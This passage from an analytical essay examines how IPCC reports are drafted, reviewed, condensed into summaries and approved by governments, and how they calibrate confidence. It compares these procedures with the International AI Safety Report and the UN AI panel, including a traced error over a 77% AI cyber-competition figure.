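But an expert on a panel is usually an expert on only a small part of the report. On the UN panel, a specialist in child safety has to judge paragraphs on cybersecurity, and may know little more about them than an educated volunteer would. If only three of the 40 members understand a passage well and all three are busy that week, it will probably stay as drafted. The example of the estate agents suggests that even relevant experience gives limited protection.

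The experiments also leave out the social side of a panel. Junior authors may hesitate to contradict a famous colleague's draft, which would strengthen its influence, or members with strong opinions may reject a draft because of who wrote it. No experiment seems to have given two real expert panels the same evidence and different drafts, so an index of 0.4 or 0.5 is only a rough guide to a draft's effect on a real panel. That effect is probably strongest when the draft arrives late, covers a subject few members know, and has a short deadline for changes.

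### AI tools as drafters

Assessment bodies have published little about their own use of AI. The IPCC's main procedures for preparing reports date from 2013, long before chatbots could draft a chapter. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues thank one person for help with checking and formatting citations and another for copyediting. The UN panel names its three drafting staff but does not state in its Preliminary Report whether they or the experts used AI to find studies, summarise them or write text.

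This silence is a little odd, because the panel recommends such tools to others. It says AI can cut the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some settings, citing a study from a dentistry journal. It also calls for "transparent data lineage" that connects every AI-generated claim to reliable evidence. The panel could meet that standard in its own reports by briefly stating which tools the drafters used, for which tasks, and who checked the results against the original studies.

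Some AI tools screen papers, which is part of a chapter scientist's job, and some also summarise them, which is part of a lead author's job. The time saved could let experts read the important studies more carefully. But if the drafters of both AI assessments search with the same two or three models, both reports may miss the same papers, even if the two writing teams share no members.

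## Answering reviewers' comments

Reviewers are the first large group of outsiders to read a draft, so they have the best chance of reversing a drafter's choices. But unlike journal referees, who can recommend rejecting a paper, IPCC reviewers can only ask for changes to a chapter, and its authors decide whether to make them.

### How the IPCC handles a comment

Lead authors first comment on each other's rough "zero order" drafts. The first formal draft then goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to read it. Next, experts and governments comment at the same time on the second draft and on a first draft of the summary for policymakers. The last round of written comments is for governments only and covers just the summary.

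Almost anyone can be an expert reviewer for the IPCC. Applicants describe their own expertise, and the IPCC rejects only those who show no relevant qualification. It therefore warns that having reviewed a report doesn't make someone an expert (IPCC, 2024). Paul Edwards, a lead author in the sixth assessment, writes in *Peer Review* (2022) that some very active reviewers had published nothing but blog posts or similar writing, though they occasionally caught significant errors.

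The support unit compiles the comments in spreadsheets and sends them to the chapter team with the reviewers' names attached. Authors must respond in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts and explain any rejection. According to Edwards, the usual reasons for rejecting a comment are that it is outside the report's scope, comes without evidence or lacks support in peer-reviewed research. He also thinks that teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists. Anonymous review would prevent that, but the co-chairs opposed it for the fifth assessment, and the IPCC (2011) decided not to address the question in its rules.

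Each chapter has two to four review editors, normally including a member of the bureau and an independent expert. Under the IPCC's rules, they attend the meetings where authors consider the comments. They give advice on controversial points but can't rewrite the text themselves. They also report to governments in writing and must make sure an annex describes any significant scientific disagreements that remain.

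Reviewers can ask to see each other's comments during the review, but the IPCC doesn't publish them until after the report is finished.

### More than 200,000 comments

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the main reports of the sixth assessment, completed in 2023.

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government round | Total | Comments to answer per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
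| Working Group I | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 | 378 |
| Working Group II | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 | 245 |
| Working Group III | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 | At least 195 |
| Synthesis report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 | – |

The last column divides the number of comments on the first and second drafts by the number of coordinating lead authors and lead authors. The IPCC lists 198 of them for Working Group I and 231 for Working Group II. For Working Group III, the calculation uses the 278 people counted in GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. That count probably includes review editors, so the true number of comments per author was likely higher.

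If each comment takes ten minutes, 378 comments take 63 hours. Many comments also cite papers that the author then has to find and read, and some authors do far more than their share of the work. Edwards writes that staff took about four months to format and distribute the first draft, run the review and compile the comments. By then the authors had rewritten much of the text, so they had to work back and forth between the old draft, the new one and the spreadsheet.

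Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) received answers from 152 authors and review editors for their *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*. Many called the duty to answer every comment a significant burden. One lead author complained that the draft had changed so much that many replies were obsolete. Since the fourth assessment, the number of comments has grown much faster than the author teams, and Working Group I's team shrank between the fifth and sixth assessments.

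The review editors had even more to check. Working Group I had 36 of them for 74,849 comments, or about 2,100 each if no two editors looked at the same comment. Edwards found one of his chapter's three review editors exceptionally diligent and the other two less so, but he describes the task as overwhelming for people with day jobs. With so many comments, it is much easier to check that each one has a reply than that the reply is good. Support unit staff helped by going back through the earlier rounds and making chapter teams answer any comments they had missed.

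### Who reviews, and which pages they read

In *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) studied the published comments on the fourth and fifth assessments, mainly those for Working Group II, and concluded that the review process was fit for purpose. Three of them had helped edit one of the reports, so they were partly judging their own work, but their data also show some weaknesses.

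At least 80% of reviewers came from developed countries. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia supplied about half of the reviewers for Working Groups I and II and a third for Working Group III. Personal contacts also seem to matter. Working Group III had 61 Dutch reviewers when one of its co-chairs was Dutch, and 21 in the next assessment. Over the same period, the number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 after a German became co-chair. Only 51 of 195 governments commented on Working Group II's report for the sixth assessment.

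Reviewers also tend to tire. On average, 35% of comments concerned the first quarter of a chapter and only 18% the last quarter. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the executive summaries at the front. Some of the pages that drew few comments only gave background, but others covered specialised subjects, such as case studies in regional chapters. By contrast, a page and a half on geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, drew 53 comments in a chapter that averaged ten per page. Reviewers are therefore least likely to challenge a drafter's choices late in a long chapter, on a subject that few of them know or care about.

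Support unit staff did a surprising amount of the reviewing, writing an average of 25% of the comments on four chapters of the fifth assessment. The first draft of the chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments, almost half of them from staff, and Palutikof and colleagues doubt that its review would have been adequate without them. Co-chairs decide whether staff review the science, and in some other working groups staff don't. The staff comments probably improved the chapters, but an author may find it harder to refuse a request from the office running the assessment than one from a stranger.

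The researchers also sorted the comments on these four chapters by subject. About half concerned the science (48% in the first round and 54% in the second). Minor corrections and points of style made up 30% overall, and the rest concerned references or policy. The exact shares are a little uncertain, because the two sorters disagreed too often with ten categories and had to merge them into five.

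Palutikof and colleagues suggest recruiting a few reviewers for each chapter who promise to read all of it, and asking review editors to look for neglected sections. Working Group I had already asked its review editors to look for such sections in the sixth assessment.

### How often comments change the text

No study appears to have measured this. Palutikof and colleagues infer from the comments' subjects that most were useful, but they didn't examine the authors' replies. A researcher would need to compare the drafts as well as read the replies, since an author who claims to have taken a comment into account may have added a paragraph or changed one word.

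For now, the best evidence comes from people who took part. Edwards writes that the first expert review "dramatically improved the draft" and brought in publications his team had missed. He is less confident about comments that challenge how a chapter frames an issue, because authors may dismiss such comments unless many people support them.

Edwards's example is the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Many reviewers were uneasy about its treatment of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. They thought the draft made this look workable on an enormous scale. The authors deflected some of the criticism by replying that the IPCC mustn't prescribe policy, and the framing stayed. Edwards considers the framing misleading, but admits that he sometimes used the same reply in his own chapter.

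Authors can easily add a paper that a reviewer says is missing, but changing a chapter's starting point takes much more work, and reviewers often ask for it when the authors have little time left. So review is probably better at correcting a drafter's facts than at changing their approach.

### The 1995 chapter on human influence

The IPCC created review editors after a dispute over its second assessment. In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve Working Group I's summary and argued about how firmly to state that people were changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers wanted softer wording. The governments agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". After the meeting, Ben Santer, the coordinating lead author of the chapter on detecting that influence, added the sentence to the chapter and made other changes.

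Critics attacked Ben Santer, the convening lead author of Chapter 8, when the IPCC report came out in 1996. *Broad Consensus or "Scientific Cleansing"?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes an organised campaign by the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, and some contrarian scientists. The physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of deception and of corrupting peer review. He objected that passages had been changed or deleted after scientists accepted the chapter, including some that expressed doubt about human influence on the climate.

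Santer and his colleagues replied that the changes were made to address comments from governments and reviewers, including some raised in Madrid, and that authors were expected to respond to such comments under the rules. The revised chapter kept a warning that scientists' ability to quantify the human influence was "currently limited".

Edwards calls the accusations demonstrably untrue, because the participating governments had agreed the changes by consensus. This is a stronger defence of the famous sentence, which the governments had debated at length, than of the smaller edits, which Santer had to work out after the meeting. Edwards also points to a gap in the rules, which he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had analysed in a 2001 book chapter. The rules set no clear point at which the review closed and the text became final, so an author could follow them and still appear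 to have tampered with a chapter.

The IPCC added review editors when it revised its procedures in 1999. Under its current rules, once governments have accepted a chapter, authors may change it only to make minor editorial corrections or to make it consistent with the summary. They must list in writing any changes made for consistency.

Santer probably had little influence on the conclusion, since governments chose its best-known wording. Later assessments reached firmer conclusions about human influence on the climate as the evidence grew, so it is hard to argue that his edits made the chapter less accurate.

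### The Himalayan glaciers

Review editors didn't prevent the IPCC's most embarrassing mistake. In the fourth assessment, published in 2007, Working Group II's chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The glaciers hold far too much ice to melt that soon. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article.

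In reviewing the passage, Japan's government asked how confident the authors were, and a British hydrologist pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The date stayed in the report, although the authors told Japan that they had made appropriate revisions and told the hydrologist that they had been unable to get the papers but would consider them for the final version.

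The authors had therefore answered each comment, as required, without dealing with the problem. Neither comment directly challenged the date, though, and the passage was in a case study late in a regional chapter, the sort of page that few reviewers read closely.

The error and other criticism led the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair to request an outside review in 2010. The InterAcademy Council, which national science academies set up to give independent advice, appointed a panel of scientists. The panel called the IPCC's review process "thorough" and accepted that any process would probably miss a few such errors, according to the Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes*. But it wanted the IPCC to enforce some existing rules more strongly, and it warned that authors under time pressure might not give every comment enough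 attention.

The IPCC's record of its 2011 decisions quotes the council's main recommendations on this point. The council recommended that review editors write a summary of the most significant issues soon after each review. Authors would then answer those issues in detail, answer other substantive comments briefly and ignore spelling corrections. The council also urged review editors to use their full authority to make authors consider the comments properly.

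This was sensible advice, because it would show a drafter facing hundreds of comments which ones an outsider considered serious. The IPCC revised its guidance for review editors, said this adequately addressed the recommendations, and raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter from two to four. But authors still had to answer every comment in the sixth assessment, so the IPCC seems to have been more willing to add review editors than to reduce the paperwork.

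It also adopted a procedure for correcting errors after publication. Anyone can report a mistake to the secretariat, and if the authors deny it, the case can eventually go to an independent committee. The procedure covers factual errors that the authors could have avoided at the time, but not matters of judgement.

### Comments on the AI reports

| | IPCC chapters | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's Preliminary Report |
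|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Self-declared experts and governments | Specialists, companies and civil society groups, as well as the Expert Advisory Panel | None mentioned |
| Who compiles comments | Support unit | Secretariat, for the Expert Advisory Panel | Not stated |
| Who checks the replies | Review editors | Nobody has this specific duty | Nobody has this specific duty |
| Published comments and replies | Yes, after the report is finished | None found | None found |

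The UK government's principles for the International AI Safety Report call for a process that is "open and publicly known", but they don't require anyone to publish reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. Outsiders also can't see what the UN panel's members said about each other's drafts.

The British secretariat has to collate the advisory panel's comments, as IPCC staff do with their reviewers' comments, but the IPCC also publishes the original comments on each chapter, so anyone can judge whether the authors dealt with them. That is how outsiders could establish that reviewers had questioned the mistaken passage on Himalayan glaciers. If an AI report included a mistake that reviewers had questioned, outsiders would not see the reviewers' comments.

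Suppose five advisers separately object that a paragraph relies too heavily on one company's tests. A staff member, acting in good faith, combines their comments into a request for "more balance on the evidence". The writers add a caveat and keep the conclusion. Each adviser may assume that nobody else objected, and the chair may never learn that five people raised the same problem. Advisers can ask for a note of dissent in the report, but they are less likely to ask if they think they are alone.

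Secrecy also makes it harder for honest drafters to defend themselves. When critics accused Santer of improper editing, he could explain which comments he was answering. If critics accused the AI report's staff of softening a finding for the British government, the staff would have no public record to point to, even if an expert had suggested the change for a good reason.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping comments private. An official may speak more freely if the comment won't embarrass a minister, and a company may reveal more about its systems. The IPCC publishes comments only after a report is finished, but its reviewers still know that their names will become public. The same practice might put off some of the people an AI assessment most needs to hear from.

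The AI reports also have far fewer reviewers than the IPCC, so Bengio and the lead writers could probably read every original comment themselves. That would remove much of the risk that staff distort the reviewers' advice. They may already do this, but outsiders can't check.

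## Condensing the report into a summary

The physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment has more than 1,500 pages. A summary for policymakers has around 30, according to *Reports* (2022), a chapter on how the IPCC writes its reports and summaries. The people who draft the summary therefore leave out most of the report and choose what most readers will see. A slanted sentence in the summary can end up in speeches and headlines, while the same sentence deep in a chapter may mislead a few specialists.

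The authors also write a technical summary, which is shorter than the chapters but longer than the other summary. For the fifth assessment, it ran to less than 100 pages per volume, according to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*. Governments accept it along with the chapters, without going through each line. Comparing the two summaries would be a good way to see what governments change, although some of the differences would come from the length.

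### Who writes the first version

According to the IPCC, authors write the first draft of the summary while preparing the second draft of the chapters. They therefore choose the main messages before the chapters are finished, and must update the summary if the chapters later change. They usually revise the summary once more after governments' last written comments and before the approval meeting. Since the fifth assessment, most summaries have also included headline statements, which condense the findings further.

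A synthesis report is harder to condense because it combines the three working group reports and any special reports from the same round. The IPCC chair leads the writing team and nominates its members after consulting the working group co-chairs, and the bureau agrees to the list. Most members are from the bureau or are chapter authors, and some are staff. So the chair has a large say in who decides which of several thousand pages matter most, and many of the people who wrote those pages aren't on the team.

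Support staff who aren't on the writing team can still influence the summary, because they edit it and know the draft better than almost anyone who will debate it.

### How line-by-line approval runs

About 450 participants met in Copenhagen from 27 October to 1 November to consider the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). Governments approved the summary line by line and adopted the longer report section by section, which the IPCC describes as roughly one page at a time.

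*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Governments consider the summary one sentence at a time. Delegates repeat their written comments, raise new objections or respond to each other. The scientists who drafted the summary explain what the sentence means and why the evidence supports it, and may suggest different wording. Discussion continues until no government objects, which can take hours for a single conclusion. Sessions sometimes run through the night.

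The summary must be consistent with the underlying report, so a delegate can't insert a claim that the chapters don't support. But a government can veto a sentence, however good the evidence for it is. The scientists running the meeting (the co-chairs, or the IPCC chair for a synthesis report) formally introduce each revision, which gives them control of the drafting.

### Eight summaries compared

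Mach and colleagues compared the final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments with the drafts that governments received for written comment. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518, excluding figures and tables.

Some passages changed much more than others. Two of the boxes in the table concern Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate.

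| Summary, fifth assessment | Passage | Words in draft | Words in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | Recent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Working Group I | Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Working Group II | Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Working Group II | Box on Article 2 | 445 | 593 |
| Working Group III | International cooperation | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis report | Box on Article 2 | 156 | 0 |

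Sensitive passages usually got longer, probably because adding an explanation or a qualification is the easiest way to settle an argument. But when governments couldn't agree, material was cut. Working Group III's summary lost three whole figures and ten figure panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Governments had already argued over how to classify countries when they approved the working group's outline.

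For one summary, Working Group II's from 2014, Mach and colleagues also had the version its authors revised just before the meeting, so they could separate the authors' changes from those made in front of governments. They counted 886 revisions and assigned each up to two purposes.

| | Authors' revisions before the meeting | Revisions during the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 598 | 288 |
| Share of the added length | 54% | 46% |
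| Purpose: clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Purpose: scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Purpose: policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Purpose: more complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Purpose: emphasis or balance | 12% | 17% |

The authors therefore made about two-thirds of the changes before the meeting began. They were responding to governments' written comments, but they decided how to respond. Anyone who judges government influence only by the arguments in the meeting will miss most of the editing.

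The study has a few weaknesses as evidence about bias. Chris Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired Working Group II, as Carnegie Science noted when it announced the results. The researchers relied on their own knowledge of why each change was made, which is valuable, but people who helped write a text may be too ready to classify a concession as a clarification. Their categories don't distinguish changes that strengthened a finding from changes that weakened it. Counting changes also gives a new example the same weight as a new adjective, though a single adjective can matter a great deal, as "discernible" did in the 1995 sentence about human influence on the climate.

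For the other seven summaries, the comparison can't show whether a change came from the authors or from the meeting. It also starts from a complete draft, so an important finding that the authors had already left out would be counted only if someone later put it back.

### Easier or harder to read

An earlier study by Barkemeyer and colleagues concluded that approval often makes summaries harder to read. It used the Flesch score, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. Mach and colleagues removed the references to chapters, which distort the score, and found that half of the eight summaries became easier to read during approval. Most also became more cohesive, meaning they connected their ideas more explicitly.

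A lead author of the fifth assessment's health chapter is less positive. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, he and his co-authors suggest that repeated rounds of comments may lead drafters to avoid clear statements. This is one person's experience, but the scores don't refute it, because a vague sentence can be short and use simple words. The scores also compare only drafts of the summary, so they don't show how much meaning was lost between the chapters and the first draft.

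### Agreement on the whole text

De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, used ethnographic methods to study how authors and governments produced the summary of the 2014 synthesis report. She looked at the procedures, figures and language that helped them agree. Her main conclusion, which complicates the term "line-by-line approval", is that they reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on each statement, because both sides wanted to see their own perspectives in it.

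If she is right, a government may accept a sentence it dislikes in exchange for one it wanted. Readers then can't assume that every government, or every author, would have endorsed any single sentence by itself. De Pryck also argues that mixing scientific and diplomatic language makes climate change look nonpolitical and detached from its context. The omission of emissions figures from Working Group III's summary fits this description, since those figures would have shown how much each group of countries emitted.

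It can be hard to establish why something disappeared, as the box on Article 2 shows. *Reports* attributes its loss to insufficient scientific information to support it, while Mach and colleagues list it among the cases where governments failed to agree. Working Group II had got a longer box on the same article approved in March 2014, seven months earlier, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the two boxes didn't need to make the same points, and the synthesis report came closer in time to the negotiations for the Paris Agreement.

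Mach and colleagues attribute successful approvals partly to how co-chairs manage the meeting. This is plausible, since a co-chair who finds wording that both Saudi Arabia and Germany can accept keeps the finding in the summary and also decides how it is worded. But neither study isolates the co-chairs' influence, which would require comparing several proposed compromises for the same passage.

### A check on drafters or a veto for states

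In an interview for Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called approval "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on governments. On this view, approval restrains drafters, since a hostile delegate will ask them to defend a weak sentence that a busy panel might let through.

The carbon budget is a good example. This is the idea that warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit leaves a fixed amount for countries to share. When governments met in September 2013 to approve Working Group I's summary, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. It was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The finding survived, and the passage nearly doubled in length. According to *Changing climate change*, review comments and rumours had warned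 the chapter's authors to expect opposition at the approval meeting, so they had made sure months beforehand that they could back up each sentence.

Critics see the same meeting as a way for governments to weaken findings they dislike. *Governmental Approval* discusses work by Compagnon and Bernstein, who suggest that the meeting gives states a lot of scope to shape the knowledge in a summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary of the 2023 synthesis report to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't go in. Here one government blocked another's proposal rather than removing something the authors had written, so the lost emissions figures are better evidence for the critics.

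Both views seem right about different kinds of error. Approval is good at catching exaggeration, because at least one of 195 governments will usually have a reason to object. It is much worse at preventing omissions, because under consensus one determined government can keep out a sentence that all the others want. On most subjects, the drafters' choices probably survive with more explanation added. On a few, such as how to group countries or who should pay, influence shifts to governments and to whoever can find wording they will all accept. The deleted material usually remains in the chapters, which few people read.

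### AI summaries without government approval

The executive summaries of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's Preliminary Report do not need government approval, so no government can veto a finding. But this also means that drafters do not have to defend each sentence aloud to people who would like it to be wrong.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report condenses about 130 pages into a three-page executive summary. Each section also begins with a box of "key information", so a reader can compare three versions of the same finding.

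Many findings keep their meaning when condensed. For example, all three versions say that developers added safeguards to some models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The executive summary also keeps the caveat that it is hard to judge how much practical barriers still hinder novices.

The executive summary condenses the section on cyberattacks less well. It reduces seven pages to four sentences, one of which incorrectly states that an AI agent in a competition "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software".

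### Tracing the 77% claim

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and fix security flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which the AI report cites, reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws. DARPA first gave the total as 70 (77%), then corrected it to 63 (86%).

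| Version | Who found the flaws | What they found | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, after correction | Seven teams' systems together | 86% of the planted flaws | None given for this figure |
| Bengio: chapter text | "One AI system" | 77% of the flaws that the organisers introduced | None |
| Bengio: key information box | "An AI agent" | 77% of vulnerabilities in real software | Top 5% of over 400 teams |
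| Bengio: executive summary | "An AI agent" | 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | None |

The first mistake is in the chapter itself, which credits one system with a joint result. No single system did that well. DARPA says the winning team was the best at finding flaws, and *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about the software that team used to repair them, reports that the team had 43 confirmed. Even if all 43 were planted flaws, that is 68% of the corrected total.

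The box also mistakenly merged two competitions. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported the ranking in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, after letting AI teams enter a security-puzzle contest with about 400 teams. They published their results in May, three months before the DARPA final. DARPA's competition started with 42 teams, and its final had no human contestants.

The change from planted flaws to flaws "present" in real software matters most for a policymaker. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on older ones, and inserted them into real programs. They could calculate a percentage only because they knew how many flaws they had inserted. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws the same programs contain, so nobody could say that an AI had found 77% of them.

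The executive summary also omits the chapter's point that the systems used conventional security tools, which makes "an AI agent" sound more self-sufficient than it was. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the seven teams relied entirely on fuzzing to trigger the flaws. Fuzzing, which long predates chatbots, means feeding a program huge numbers of inputs until something breaks. These teams did use language models to suggest some of the inputs.

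Not every change exaggerated the result. The executive summary leaves out the mistaken ranking, but also the word "autonomously", which was correct. It doesn't mention the 18 real flaws that the teams found and nobody had planted, arguably the most impressive result of the competition. The corrected joint figure is also higher than 77%. The changes look much more like the work of several people hurriedly shortening each other's sentences than an attempt to frighten ministers.

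"In one competition, seven AI systems together found 86% of the flaws planted in real software" is one word longer than the published sentence, so lack of space isn't a good excuse.

ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026), written for people who work in cybersecurity and legal data, repeats the mistake and makes it more explicit by naming the DARPA competition and saying the agent's score put it in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. The competition's name appears in the chapter and the ranking in the box, so the writer had apparently looked beyond the executive summary.

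The summary's broader claim, that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities, was true and now has much stronger support, including the decades-old flaws described in the UN panel's report. A policymaker who believed the 77% figure would have reached roughly the right conclusion from bad evidence. One traced finding can't show how common such errors are, although the UN panel's executive summary misstated a statistic about American jobs in much the same way.

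Government approval would probably have caught some of this. A delegate who asked where the chapter mentioned 77% of the flaws "present in real software" would have learned that the competition's organisers had planted the flaws. But IPCC delegates check a summary against the chapters, and this chapter already credited one system with the work of seven. Finding that error required checking DARPA's announcement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the AI report and had all supported the competition, so some of their staff probably knew the correct result. Either the reviewers didn't notice the mistake or the writers didn't act on their comments.

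## Stating confidence and disagreement

Panel members can agree on how to describe a risk while disagreeing about how likely it is. In the executive summary of its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Because of the word "may", a member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 40% could both accept that statement, but a minister reading it couldn't tell how far apart their estimates were.

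Conditions work in a similar way. The panel also writes that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". Members who expect progress to slow can sign that forecast alongside members who don't. A drafter who writes such phrases well makes agreement possible, and also decides how much of the disagreement readers see.

### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

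The IPCC tries to limit this freedom with calibrated language, fixed words for confidence or likelihood that are used under written rules. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The 13 people who wrote them included working group co-chairs and support unit staff.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose a confidence level on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

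Confidence is a judgement about how sound a finding is, not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, they use a separate scale.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors can use a few extra terms, such as "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. They must explain in the chapter how they got from the evidence to the rating. They can state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, without a qualifier.

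Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, quote the fifth assessment on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's authors judged it likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). These judgements are far more informative than "may be large". But the second fits the rules awkwardly, because Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should have high or very high confidence before they assign a likelihood.

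The IPCC kept the same approach for its sixth assessment, despite complaints that authors had applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear (Janzwood, *Confident, likely, or both*).

### Choices the rules leave open

Mastrandrea and colleagues openly allow some discretion: authors can give different confidence levels to findings with the same ratings for evidence and agreement.

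Suppose a chapter team is assessing whether AI tools help novices carry out cyberattacks. It has several decent studies, mostly of training exercises, and nearly everyone interprets them the same way. The team rates this as medium evidence and high agreement. A drafter could then write either "medium confidence" or "high confidence" without breaking any rule.

The drafter could also change the claim instead of the rating. "AI tools help novices attack real companies" might deserve only low confidence, so the drafter could write "AI tools help novices complete training exercises", which might deserve high confidence. Authors are supposed to save low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, so the claim about real companies might never appear. Readers would then see a confident statement about exercises and nothing about real attacks, which they cared about more.

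Drafters also have a choice in how they report probabilities. Suppose ten authors privately estimate the chance of some event at 40, 55, 60, 70, 70, 75, 80, 80, 90 and 95%. The median is 72.5%, so a drafter who wants to report the middle view will write "likely", which fits seven of the ten estimates. A drafter who wants more of the authors to agree will write "more likely than not", which fits nine. Seeking agreement therefore favours the weaker claim, because the author at 95% may find it feeble but can't call it false, while the author at 40% can call "likely" false.

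A weaker claim can sound more alarming, though. If nine authors put the chance of a disaster at 2% and the tenth puts it at 15%, "very unlikely" fits nine of them and "unlikely" fits all ten. The wording that everyone can accept makes the disaster sound more probable than most of them think it is. This could easily happen in an AI assessment, since some of the risks are catastrophes that many experts consider improbable.

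Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Comparing these estimates with the joint wording would at least show the team what the wording had left out.

### Do climate scientists understate?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate science is biased towards understatement, not the alarmism its critics often allege. They reviewed earlier comparisons between the IPCC's projections and what happened. Temperature projections were mostly accurate, but in 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, and between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC had also left out the greenhouse gases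 that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists prize restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists also remember the criticism that follows false alarms. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman promised no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell".

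Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist then on the editorial board of the journal that published the paper, objected in *Science is the Shortcut* (2013) that this was far too little evidence. He counted 11 comparisons in the paper: five accurate projections, five underestimates and one overestimate. The IPCC's 2007 assessment alone had 2,744 findings, so anyone could pick out a few overestimates, such as the mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers.

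Pielke has a point. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, at least five of six errors would be underestimates about 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64). The cases also aren't independent, because three are successive projections of sea level. The pattern is suggestive, but it can't support a general rule that things are worse than the IPCC says.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues studied the IPCC's wording, not its accuracy. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the fifth assessment. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower. The top category on each scale made up at most 8% of the terms in the summaries and in the main text of the chapters. They called the tone "remarkably conservative".

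A count like this can't show understatement unless somebody knows how confident the authors should have been. It also misses the most secure findings, because authors state those as facts with no qualifier. For example, the summary states without a qualifier that the combined effect of human and natural influences has been to add energy to the climate system. It then rates ten separate contributions to that effect, six of them at medium confidence or lower. The count therefore includes several cautious terms about the contributions but leaves out the firm conclusion they support.

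Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge much of this and suggest a separate top category for established facts. Corey Bradshaw went further in the University of Adelaide's *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change*, saying that the certainty is "in reality much higher than even the IPCC implies", but the word counts don't establish that.

Average ratings were almost the same in the chapters, the technical summary and the summary that governments approved. So there is no sign that the people who condensed the report, or the governments that argued over it, made it more cautious overall. Changes to a few important findings might still not show up in an average.

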